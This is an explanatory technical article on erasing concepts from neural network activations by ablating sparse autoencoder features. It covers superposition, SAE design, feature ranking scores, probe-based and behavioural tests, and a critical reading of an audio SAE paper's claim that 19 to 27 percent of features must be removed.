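# Erasing a concept by removing interpretable features: how many features it takes and what the number shows about disentanglement

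## What does it mean to erase a concept by removing features?

Concept erasure means deleting one kind of information from a neural network's internal activity, such as a speaker's accent, the gender of the person a text describes, or a painter's style, while keeping everything else. In most older methods, researchers use labelled examples to compute the direction in the network's activity that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, then delete that direction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traces these methods back to one that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016.

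A newer approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits the original network's activity into thousands of learned features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as laughter or a particular vowel. To erase a concept, researchers find the features tied to it, set them to zero, and test whether the concept is gone and whether anything else got worse. They have used the method to remove gender cues from a classifier meant to predict only profession, and to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a language model. They also use it to test SAEs, since a good SAE should make concepts easy to erase. Erasure has taken anywhere from one feature to several thousand, depending on the network, the concept and the test.

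### Activations and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers, called an activation. Whisper, a speech recogniser, and HuBERT, a model trained on unlabelled speech, both process audio in frames of a fiftieth of a second. In the versions that *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) studied most closely, each frame becomes a list of 768 numbers at each of twelve layers. Each position in the list is a neuron, one of the network's own units.

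Erasure would be simple if each neuron represented one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image networks come close to this, but in large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and most respond to a mixture of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Switching that neuron off to erase city names would also damage how the model handles dates and code.

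The leading explanation is superposition. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, usually spanning many neurons, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons. Because these directions overlap slightly, concepts interfere, and when one is present, others appear weakly present too. Storing the extra concepts is worth this interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two concepts that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

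Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to compress five properties of the input, of differing importance, into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the −0.81s, but the 0.31s remain unless the network filters them out some other way.

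The authors cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows without experiment, using the pigeonhole principle, that if a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron. How many concepts a real layer holds is uncertain.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock. Neuroscientists and statisticians worked on this problem for decades under the names of sparse coding and dictionary learning, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, present SAEs as a direct continuation of that work. An SAE consists of two equations. The first, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into feature values:

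f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those values:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In the SAEs of Aparin and colleagues, *x* has 768 numbers and f(x) has 6,144, one for each feature. The matrix W_enc and the offsets b_enc determine how strongly each feature responds to a given activation. The function σ keeps only a few responses and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the network's activation space, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant b_dec. Training adjusts W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec to minimize the squared difference between *x* and x̂. The remaining difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

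The number of active features has to be limited, because otherwise 6,144 units can copy 768 numbers without revealing anything about them. Early SAEs discouraged activity by penalizing the sum of the feature values, which also shrank those values. A later design, TopK, keeps the *k* largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, but it uses as many features for a silent frame as for one with many sounds.

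Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule. BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* activations. With *k* = 50 and two frames, it keeps 100 values, of which 15 might fall in one frame and 85 in the other. In their trials on language models, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80, depending on the input. After training, when inputs may arrive one at a time, the SAE instead zeroes any value below a fixed threshold. Aparin and colleagues used this design with *k* = 50, so on average fewer than one feature in a hundred is active in a frame.

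The experimenter chooses the total number of features, called the dictionary size. Aparin and colleagues compared dictionaries 8 and 32 times as wide as the activation, found little difference in reconstruction quality, and kept the smaller. For *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs on language models, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features and also evaluated existing ones of up to a million. Any count of features removed depends on this choice. A hundred features are 1.6 percent of a dictionary of 6,144 but about 0.15 percent of one of 65,536.

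The SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, without labels for concepts such as laughter or accents. A person has to work out afterwards which features, if any, correspond to a concept.

### Probes

Researchers usually test whether a concept is present in an activation with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w · x + b, and classifies the concept as present when the result is above zero. Barez and colleagues date the method's peak to 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to test whether word classes, semantic roles or sentence length could be read off a layer. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it.

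In erasure experiments, it also matters when the probe is trained. A fixed probe is trained before any features are removed, so it measures only whether the signal it relied on has weakened. A retrained probe is trained on what remains and can pick up traces of the concept that the fixed probe never used, which makes it a stricter test of erasure.

### The procedure in five steps

Studies differ in detail, but most follow the same course.

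1. Label data. The experimenter collects inputs with and without the concept. For accents, Aparin and colleagues took 1,500 recordings each of American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish speakers. Checking for collateral damage requires labels for other concepts too.
2. Rank the features by how well each separates the labelled groups. The formulas for this vary, and so do the resulting lists.
3. Ablate the top of the list, that is, set those features to zero on every input, whatever value the encoder gave them. (Some experimenters clamp them to a negative value instead.)
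4. Decode. The decoder turns the edited feature values back into an activation, which takes the place of the original, and the later layers of the network run on it. If the only test is a probe on this same layer, the edited activation goes straight to the probe and the rest of the network need not run at all.
5. Test the target and everything else. Karvonen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, trained one probe for each of several related classes, ablated the features most relevant to one class, and measured the accuracy of every probe. If the features are well separated, one probe fails and the others carry on as before.

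The experimenter then repeats steps 3 to 5 with more features until the target fails the test. "Erased" therefore means erased according to a stated test, which can be a probe or the network's behaviour, such as a language model's answers or an image generator's pictures.

SAEBench sets features to zero because this can be a weak way to change a network's behaviour. A large change to a few important features can alter behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others, so success with that method reveals little about where the concept is. Zeroing removes a concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found all the features that carry it.

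### A worked example

A toy network has activations of three numbers, and its SAE has four features and no constant term. The features respond to laughter, a voice, music and a hum, and their directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), respectively. For one frame the activation is (4.5, 2.0, 1.0), and the encoder gives laughter a value of 2, the voice 3, music 0 and the hum 1.

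The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), 3 × (1, 0, 0) and 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to get (4.2, 2.2, 0.8). The reconstruction error is the original minus this, (0.3, −0.2, 0.2). Suppose also that one crude fixed probe outputs "laughter" when the second number is above 1, and another outputs "hum" when the third is above 0.9.

| Activation | Values | Laughter probe | Hum probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4.5, 2.0, 1.0) | present | present |
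| Rebuilt, nothing ablated | (4.2, 2.2, 0.8) | present | absent |
| Rebuilt, laughter ablated | (3.0, 0.6, 0.8) | absent | absent |
| Laughter ablated, error added back | (3.3, 0.4, 1.0) | absent | present |

Ablating the laughter feature makes the laughter probe fail either way. The hum was lost in the second row, before any ablation, because the SAE rebuilt the activation imperfectly. An experimenter who compared the third row with the first would wrongly attribute that loss to the ablation. Adding the error back restores the hum and makes the whole operation equivalent to subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the original activation. However, the error contains whatever the SAE failed to capture, possibly including some of the laughter, which a retrained probe might find.

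The first number also falls, from 4.5 to 3.3 with the error added back, even though the voice feature kept its value of 3. Because the directions for laughter and voice overlap, anything that reads the voice off that number now gets a weaker signal. This is interference from superposition again, and it would happen even with a perfect reconstruction.

An SAE's reconstruction can affect some of a network's behaviors more than others. When Aparin and colleagues inserted an SAE into Whisper and changed no features, the word error rate on clean speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.2 percent. But on a set of noise recordings without intelligible speech, the share that Whisper wrongly registered as speech fell from 51 to 36 percent, an improvement they left for further study. Unless the reconstruction error is added back, the fair baseline for an erasure is therefore the network with its SAE inserted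 and every feature intact.

### Compactness and modularity

The number of features it takes to erase a concept and the harm done to other concepts are separate quantities that reflect two properties of a representation. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call a representation compact if only one or a few of its dimensions carry a given concept, and modular if each dimension carries information about at most one concept. In an SAE, the dimensions are the features. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics, that others call compactness "completeness" and modularity "disentanglement". SAEBench pairs "completeness" with "isolation".

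Neither property implies the other. In the two invented tables below, each cell is a feature's average value on recordings that contain the concept. The first dictionary is modular but not compact.

| Feature | Laughter | Whispering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.7 |

The second is compact but not modular.

| Feature | Laughter | Whispering |
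|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 |

Erasing laughter takes three ablations in the first dictionary and leaves the signal for whispering intact. In the second dictionary it takes only one, but that ablation also removes more than half of the signal for whispering. The second dictionary is therefore worse for deleting one concept and keeping the other, even though it needs fewer ablations.

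Researchers disagree about whether compactness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition of disentanglement. They point out that a single number from 0 to 360 degrees is a compact way to represent an object's orientation, but it places 359 degrees and 1 degree at opposite ends of the scale although the two orientations are nearly the same. Two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, keep similar orientations close together. They add that forcing a network towards the smallest possible code can leave its training stuck in a poor solution. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that facial expression and the phonetic content of speech are also unlikely to fit on one dimension. If they are right, a speech concept that takes many features to erase may not be poorly organised. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, consider a person who has to inspect the features one by one.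 Such a person can manage about twenty, so SAEBench concentrates on ablations of that size.

Real SAEs seem to resemble the first table more than the second. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features were sensitive to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over several features, and a probe's accuracy generally kept rising until it used about ten of them. Four concepts in artificial sentences are an easy case, and the ten features needed to read a concept may not be enough to erase it.

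Modularity is also limited by correlations between concepts, which no SAE can remove. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit pictures labelled by type and colour. These are different concepts, but knowing that a fruit is a banana helps predict its colour, so some part of the representation will relate to both. Ablating the "banana" features would then remove some information about yellow.

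## How is the number of features needed measured?

Researchers rank the features, ablate more and more of them from the top of the list, and plot how the test result changes. They read the number of features needed off this curve at the point they count as failure. For the same SAE and concept, the reported number can differ several-fold depending on which ranking, test, and failure point the researcher chooses, and on the total used to convert the number to a percentage.

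### Ranking the features

The measured number depends on how well the features are ranked, because they are removed in ranked order until the test no longer detects the concept. Suppose 40 of 6,144 features carry laughter. A perfect ranking puts those 40 first and gives 40. A ranking that puts 39 of them first and the last at position 900 gives 900, if the test is strict enough to detect one remaining feature. In a randomly shuffled list, the last of the 40 is on average at position 40 × 6,145 / 41, or about 5,995. The measured number is therefore an upper limit on how many features need to be removed, and a much smaller set might have passed the same test.

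Aparin and colleagues rank by the Fisher score, a statistic from 1936. For two groups it is

F = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the feature's value on inputs with the concept, and m₀ and v₀ are the same for inputs without it. The score is high when the two means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group.

In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues use a probe attribution score, which also depends on where the feature points:

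I = (d_a · P)(a_pos − a_neg)

Here d_a is the feature's direction in the decoder, P is the weight vector of a linear probe for the concept, and a_pos and a_neg are the feature's mean values on inputs with and without the concept. The product d_a · P is how much the probe's output rises for each unit of the feature. Multiplying it by a_pos − a_neg gives I, the feature's contribution to the gap between the probe's average outputs on the two groups, so ablating the feature shrinks that gap by exactly I.

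The two scores can conflict. In the invented example below, an SAE with four features rebuilds every recording perfectly. A fixed probe's output averages +0.75 on recordings with laughter and −0.75 on the others, a gap of 1.5.

| Feature | Mean, laughter | Mean, other | Variance, laughter | Variance, other | d · P | Fisher score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
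| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution score ranks feature 1 first. Ablating it lowers the average output on laughter from +0.75 to −0.85, so the probe stops detecting laughter after one removal. The Fisher score ranks feature 1 third, behind feature 2, which is faint but consistent, and feature 3, which points in a direction the probe hardly uses. After the first two removals, the average output on laughter is still +0.36. The probe fails only at the third, so changing the ranking alone triples the number of features needed.

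The attribution formula uses a difference in means because of features like feature 4, which adds 3.2 to the probe's output on every recording and so doesn't help distinguish laughter from other sounds.

The Fisher score does better if the researcher retrains the probe. A new probe can give feature 2 a larger weight, and feature 2 separates the groups more cleanly than feature 1, so a strict test would require removing feature 2 as well. But both scores rate each feature separately, so neither detects information that only a combination of features carries.

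Rankings of this kind can be poor guides to which features affect the network's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by statistical association with the answer. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top feature altered the activation four times as much. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it is only an illustration.

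Guo and colleagues' broader evidence comes from four pairs of language models and SAEs. For each prompt they computed the gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes for a tiny change in each number of the activation, and multiplied it by the change that ablating a feature would make to the activation. (If the output is a linear probe on the same layer, the gradient is P, which is how the attribution score arises.) Among single ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a probe. The probe may do worse partly because, if it reads only the last word, it predicts no change from ablating a feature that fires earlier in the sentence. Guo and colleagues also prove that no statistic computed from ordinary inputs and outputs can determine an ablation's effect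 in general, because an ablation can produce activations that no ordinary input produces.

### Random removal as a control

Ablating enough features of any kind eventually damages everything, so researchers also ablate the same number of random features for comparison. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a probe that classifies actions in video. Ablating the 50 features with the largest probe weights lowered its accuracy from 19.1 to 16.3 percent, while ablating 50 random ones left it at 19.2 percent. The features with the largest weights mattered more to the probe than random ones, though the loss was small.

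A random control is easy to beat. If 50 of 6,144 features are active in an average frame, removing 100 random features takes out fewer than one of those 50 on average. The top-ranked features usually fire often on the concept, so removing them changes the activation far more. A fairer control would use random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the ranked ones.

### Three tests of erasure

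*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal erasure through a model's answers. Let M be a model that assigns each input x a concept label, and let c be the concept to erase. The ideal edited model M′ satisfies

M′(x) ≠ M(x) if M(x) = c, and M′(x) = M(x) otherwise.

Removing the features must change the label of every input that was labelled c and leave all other labels unchanged. This definition doesn't specify M, which assigns the labels. M can be a fixed probe, a retrained probe or the network's own behaviour, and each can miss something.

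A fixed probe takes little compute, but it can indicate erasure too early, because the concept may survive in directions that have little weight in the probe's sum. Its accuracy can also drop when no information about the concept has been removed. For example, ablating feature 4 in the table lowers the probe's output by 3.2 on every recording, which takes the group averages from +0.75 and −0.75 to −2.45 and −3.95. The probe then classifies nearly every recording as free of laughter, but the gap between the averages is still 1.5, and moving the threshold would restore the original accuracy.

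Retraining the probe corrects both faults, because retraining fits new weights and a new threshold. A retrained probe may be too strict a test for some purposes, since it can detect information that the network never uses. A linear probe can also be too lenient, because a more complex classifier might recover information that a weighted sum cannot extract.

The result also depends on whether the probe's input includes the reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues usually add the error back in SAEBench, so a retrained probe may never fall to chance if part of the concept is in the error. The probes of Aparin and colleagues use only what the SAE captured, so they can fall to chance even if the error contains the concept.

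Testing behaviour shows whether the network still acts on the concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared an existing linear probe for truth with the behaviour of a version of Gemma-2-9B told to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between the two answers was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

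They then ablated features that were high on both lists, an equal number that were high only on the probe's list, and an equal number chosen at random. Ablating shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. But the probe's own output changed by 24 percent for the probe-only features and only 5 percent for the shared ones, so a researcher who relied on the probe would have credited the probe-only features with the larger effect. When they ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap in flipped answers shrank, with shared features flipping 12 percent and probe-only features 8.5 percent.

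A change in behaviour may not mean the concept has been erased. In a run on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The ablation pushed the model towards one answer and did not make it more accurate. Behaviour can also change because the ablation has damaged the model more generally, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still gave one of the two permitted answers, and it always did.

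A network's behaviour can stay the same after a probe stops detecting the concept. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) edits features in one block of an image generator until a probe on that block's raw activations detects the object in at most 5 percent of the image patches where it did before. Later blocks or the text prompt can put the object back, so Baker also tests the finished images. A network that stops showing a concept may still encode it and show it on prompts that the researcher didn't try.

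### How regularisation can hide a concept

Researchers usually train probes with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps prevent the probe from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The most common form, L2, penalises the sum of the squared weights. After an ablation, the same penalty can stop a retrained probe from using faint traces of the concept, because the probe would need large weights to detect them.

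Suppose two features are still active after an ablation, and the researcher retrains a probe on 100 recordings, half of them with laughter. One feature is weak but perfectly reliable, with a value of 0.05 on every recording with laughter and 0 on the rest. The other is unrelated to laughter and has a value of 3 on a random half of the recordings, which by chance includes 27 with laughter and 23 without.

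Without a penalty, a logistic regression (a linear probe that outputs a probability) can raise the weight on the faint feature until it classifies every recording correctly. A common default penalty adds half the sum of the squared weights to the total training loss. With this penalty, the weight is about 1.2 on the faint feature and 0.1 on the loud one, so the faint feature changes the output by only 0.06 and the loud one changes it by 0.3. The loud feature therefore determines every classification, and accuracy on new recordings is 50 percent. By this test laughter has been erased, even though the faint feature still marks it without error.

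Rescaling the features removes much of this handicap. Baker divides each feature by its largest value before training the penalised probe that selects features. The faint feature in the example would then have a value of 1 on laughter, and the probe would easily select it.

In real SAEs, the probe's L2 penalty can have a large effect on the number of features needed. For spoken vowels, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 160 to 400 features when they retrained the probe with the default penalty and more than 1,000 when they retrained it with none. They prefer the larger number, arguing that an unpenalised probe can use whatever information is left.

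Without a penalty, a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so it may do badly on new examples even though the concept is still there. Aparin and colleagues had more features than examples, and they report that their unpenalised probes converged poorly and were numerically unstable. Results from a single penalty setting are therefore weak evidence about whether a concept is gone. The evidence for erasure is stronger if probes with several settings all fail on rescaled features.

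### The stopping rule

On a removal curve, the erasure point is where the test for the target concept falls to chance, and the damage point is where test results begin to drop for a concept that was meant to stay. If the erasure point comes first, clean removal is possible, because removing any number of features between the two points erases the target and spares the other concepts.

Chance accuracy depends on the mix of test examples. If a fifth of the recordings have an Irish accent, a probe that always outputs "not Irish" is right 80 percent of the time. Researchers can balance the test set so that chance accuracy is 50 percent, or use a measure such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and averages 0 for guessing, whatever the mix.

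The invented curve below uses balanced sets, so chance is 50 percent. Each cell gives the percentage of recordings that a probe classifies correctly. The last column gives the accuracy for laughter when the researcher removes the same number of features at random.

| Features removed | Laughter, fixed probe | Laughter, retrained probe | Whispering, retrained probe | Laughter, retrained probe, random removal |
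|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| 50 | 71 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| 100 | 51 | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| 200 | 50 | 79 | 93 | 96 |
| 400 | 50 | 66 | 92 | 95 |
| 800 | 50 | 51 | 90 | 95 |
| 1,200 | 50 | 50 | 84 | 94 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 68 | 92 |

Suppose laughter counts as erased once a probe for it scores within two points of chance, and another concept counts as damaged once it has lost more than five points. Laughter is then erased at 100 features by the fixed probe and at 800 by the retrained probe, while whispering is damaged at 1,200. This leaves a margin for clean removal of 1,100 features by the fixed probe and 400 by the retrained one. If the researcher tolerates a loss of less than two points, whispering is already damaged at 400 features, before laughter is erased by the retrained probe, so clean removal is impossible by that measure. The steps in the table also limit precision,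 since the retrained probe could have reached the erasure threshold anywhere between 400 and 800 features.

The damage point is the earliest failure among the concepts the researcher tests, so testing more concepts can make it earlier but never later. It also depends on the probe. Retraining the probe is a strict test of whether laughter is gone but a lenient test of whether whispering is intact. A new probe can make up for damage by relying on whatever signal is left, while the network's later layers keep their old weights and may depend on the part that was removed.

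The effect of ablation does not always grow steadily with the number of features. Tiwari and colleagues found that the number of flips rose with the number of shared features to a peak near 96, then declined, because features lower on the list pushed the answer the other way. In the video experiment, accuracy partly recovered when the number of ablated features rose to 100. A researcher who stops at the first dip in accuracy can therefore report a concept as erased when a few more ablations would bring it back. It is safer to continue ablating and report the point after which the target stays at chance.

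Some studies fix the number of features instead and measure the effect. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) raised the number until different SAEs gave clearly different results, found that larger language models needed more features, and called the best choice an open problem. SAEBench uses six sizes, from 5 to 500 features. Researchers choose these numbers, so they don't measure how many features erasure needs.

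Baker's count is the smallest number of features a probe needs to reach 95 percent of the accuracy it would have with the whole dictionary, up to a maximum of 64. It measures how many features are enough to detect an object, but the object may still be detectable from the remaining features.

### Turning the count into a share

Researchers often report the number of features removed as a percentage of the dictionary. A thousand features are 20 percent of a dictionary of 5,000 and 5 percent of a dictionary of 20,000. If only 2,500 of the 5,000 features ever fire, deleting the other 2,500 would change nothing, and the 1,000 removed are 40 percent of the features that fire.

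The number of features that ever fire can be far below the dictionary size. Aparin and colleagues counted the features that fired at least once over a set number of steps. In larger dictionaries a smaller share fired, though the total still grew. The total was always at least twice the length of the activation, so with activations of 768 numbers, as few as 1,536 of 6,144 features may have fired. The count also depends on the audio, because a feature that responds to violins may fire in training but never in a test on speech.

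Neither the number of features nor their share of the dictionary can be reliably compared across dictionary sizes. Suppose erasing laughter takes 1,000 features in a dictionary of 5,000, which is then replaced with a dictionary of 20,000. If every old feature has split into four narrower ones, erasure takes 4,000 features and the share stays at 20 percent. If the extra 15,000 features all represent other concepts, erasure still takes 1,000 and the share falls to 5 percent.

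In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of ablations, most kinds of SAE became worse at removing an unwanted concept as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that feature splitting is at least partly responsible. The same number of ablations touches a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but this does not seem to fully explain the decline, because the larger dictionaries still did worse when they compared a range of removal sizes.

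## What does the figure of 19 to 27 percent measure?

Aparin and colleagues report in their abstract that their features separate sounds such as background noises, laughter and whispering well, "requiring removal of only 19-27% of features to erase a concept". Both numbers come from an experiment on one concept, the spoken letter "A". After they had removed 19 percent of the SAE's features, a retrained probe could barely recognise "A", but it could still recognise the other vowels until they had removed more than 27 percent. The range therefore runs from the point where "A" is erased to the point where the other vowels are damaged, which leaves 8 percentage points for clean removal.

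### Training the SAE

The activations come from the twelfth and last layer of HuBERT-base. HuBERT learned by predicting labels for masked stretches of English speech. Those labels came from an earlier round of training the same model.

Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on each of its layers for 200,000 steps of 2,500 activations each. This comes to 500 million activations, or just under 2,800 hours of audio at 50 frames a second. About 40 percent came from speech, 45 percent from music and 15 percent from other sounds, such as household noise. They gave small collections of non-speech sound a high weight so that the SAEs would learn features for them too. They also mixed noise into the audio with a probability of 5 percent, and music with a probability of 2.5 percent, at levels from as loud as the original down to a hundredth of its power.

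They tried three rules for limiting the number of active features and chose BatchTopK, which did slightly better than the others. They chose an average of 50 active features per frame over 25, 75, 100 and 200 because it best balanced accurate reconstruction, sparsity and the number of features that never fire. They left out a third network, the audio compressor EnCodec, because an SAE on its last layer had only about as many working features as the activation had dimensions. The results therefore describe networks on which SAEs worked reasonably well.

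Because the SAE also had to reconstruct the sounds of guitars and traffic, the features removed to erase "A" probably make up more than 19 percent of those that respond to a spoken letter.

### Erasing the letter "A"

The test recordings come from AVLetters2, in which five speakers say the letters of the English alphabet. Aparin and colleagues focused on the vowels because they considered them simple sounds made with a single articulation. But in most English accents, the names of "A", "I" and "O" glide from one vowel sound to another, and "A" ends close to the sound of "E". Even if the SAE separated the sounds well, a feature for that ending would be active for both letters.

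They ranked the 6,144 features by Fisher score for "A" and removed them starting with the highest. After each removal they retrained a logistic regression on the remaining features, with no penalty on large weights. They trained on five sevenths of the recordings and tested on the other two sevenths, with every speaker and letter in the same proportion in both parts. The regression took the feature values directly as input, so the experiment does not test how HuBERT uses them.

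The score for each vowel is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the probe's yes-or-no answers with the true labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of recordings that the probe correctly labels as having the vowel and as not having it. FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Imagine a test on 100 recordings, 20 of which are "E". If the probe finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly labels 4 of the other 80 as "E", then

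MCC = (16 × 76 − 4 × 4) / √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75

The same probe would have an accuracy of 92 percent.

Removing the first 1,152 features almost entirely erased "A". The MCC for the other vowels stayed above 0.75 until more than 27 percent of the features, or about 1,660, had been removed. The paper interprets this margin of about 500 features as a sign that some of the features are disentangled.

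The thresholds at both ends of the margin are loose. When the concept is "almost entirely" erased, the probe still does better than chance, and a probe with an MCC of 0.75 can miss one "E" in five, as in the example. A stricter threshold at either end would narrow the margin.

### Why the abstract is easy to misread

Aparin and colleagues found that erasing accent took about 2,000 features, or a third of the dictionary, so 19 to 27 percent is not the range from the easiest concept to erase to the hardest. A reader could easily take it for one, because the abstract gives the percentages in the same sentence as laughter and whispering.

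Aparin and colleagues also plot no removal curve for laughter or whispering. Their curves cover the five vowels and four classification tasks (gender, noise, accent and emotion). For laughter and whispering, they looked instead for single features that detect the sound, which doesn't show how many features must be removed before the sound can no longer be detected. The abstract still had the same wording when they published the paper in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

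### How the ranking affects both figures

The Fisher ranking for "A" can put features for other vowels near the top, even if every feature responds to only one vowel. The table gives an example in which the test set has equal numbers of the five vowels and each feature's value is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. It compares a perfect detector for "E" with a weak feature for "A" that fires on only a fifth of the "A" recordings.

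| Feature | Mean on "A" | Mean on other vowels | Variance on "A" | Variance on other vowels | Fisher score for "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every "E" and nothing else | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |
| Fires on a fifth of "A" and nothing else | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |

Following this ranking means deleting the "E" detector before the weak "A" feature. More generally, in this set-up a perfect detector for any other vowel ranks above every "A" feature that fires on fewer than a quarter of the "A" recordings. The order of removal may therefore cause some of the damage to the other vowels, and a ranking that left out their detectors might have moved the damage point beyond 27 percent.

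The "E" detector has a high score because its firing rules out "A", and a retrained probe can use that information. Suppose a perfect dictionary had exactly one feature for each of the five vowels. If the "A" feature were ablated, a retrained probe could still answer "A" whenever none of the other four features fired. To make the probe fail, the experimenter would have to damage at least one other vowel, even though the dictionary could not be better organised.

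This problem shrinks if the test set includes the consonants. With 25 other letters instead of four other vowels, the Fisher score of the "E" detector falls from 0.33 to 0.04, and a probe would need to rule out 25 letters to identify "A" by elimination. The number of features needed to erase a vowel depends on which other letters are in the test.

### The same test with a penalised probe

Aparin and colleagues ran the test for all five vowels with two versions of the probe. They began with the default L2 penalty, as earlier erasure studies had done, and raised the limit on training steps from 100 to 10,000 because the probe was not converging. They then repeated the test without the penalty and reported that result in the main text. They give an exact count only for "A".

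| Test on HuBERT's last layer | Features removed | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five vowels erased, default L2 penalty | 160 to 400 | 2.6 to 6.5 percent |
| Any of the five vowels erased, no penalty | more than 1,000 | more than 16 percent |
| "A" almost erased, no penalty | 1,152 | 18.75 percent |
| Other vowels damaged while removing "A", no penalty | more than about 1,660 | more than 27 percent |

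Changing the penalty alone changes the count for "A" by a factor of about three to seven. With the default penalty, the authors could have reported that removing 3 to 6 percent of the features was enough. They distrust that result because a penalised probe can miss faint remaining traces of a vowel. The gap between the two counts suggests that much of the vowel information lies in features that are weak or help only slightly, although one or two top-ranked features are enough to recognise a vowel.

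The penalty also changes how the SAE compares with HuBERT's own neurons. With the penalty, erasing a vowel meant deleting fewer SAE features than original neurons. Without it, erasing "A" took 1,152 features, more than the 768 neurons in the whole activation. Deleting all 768 neurons would erase "A" and everything else, so under this stricter probe, erasing "A" cannot take fewer SAE features than neurons. Any advantage the SAE has must be that it can erase "A" while preserving the other vowels.

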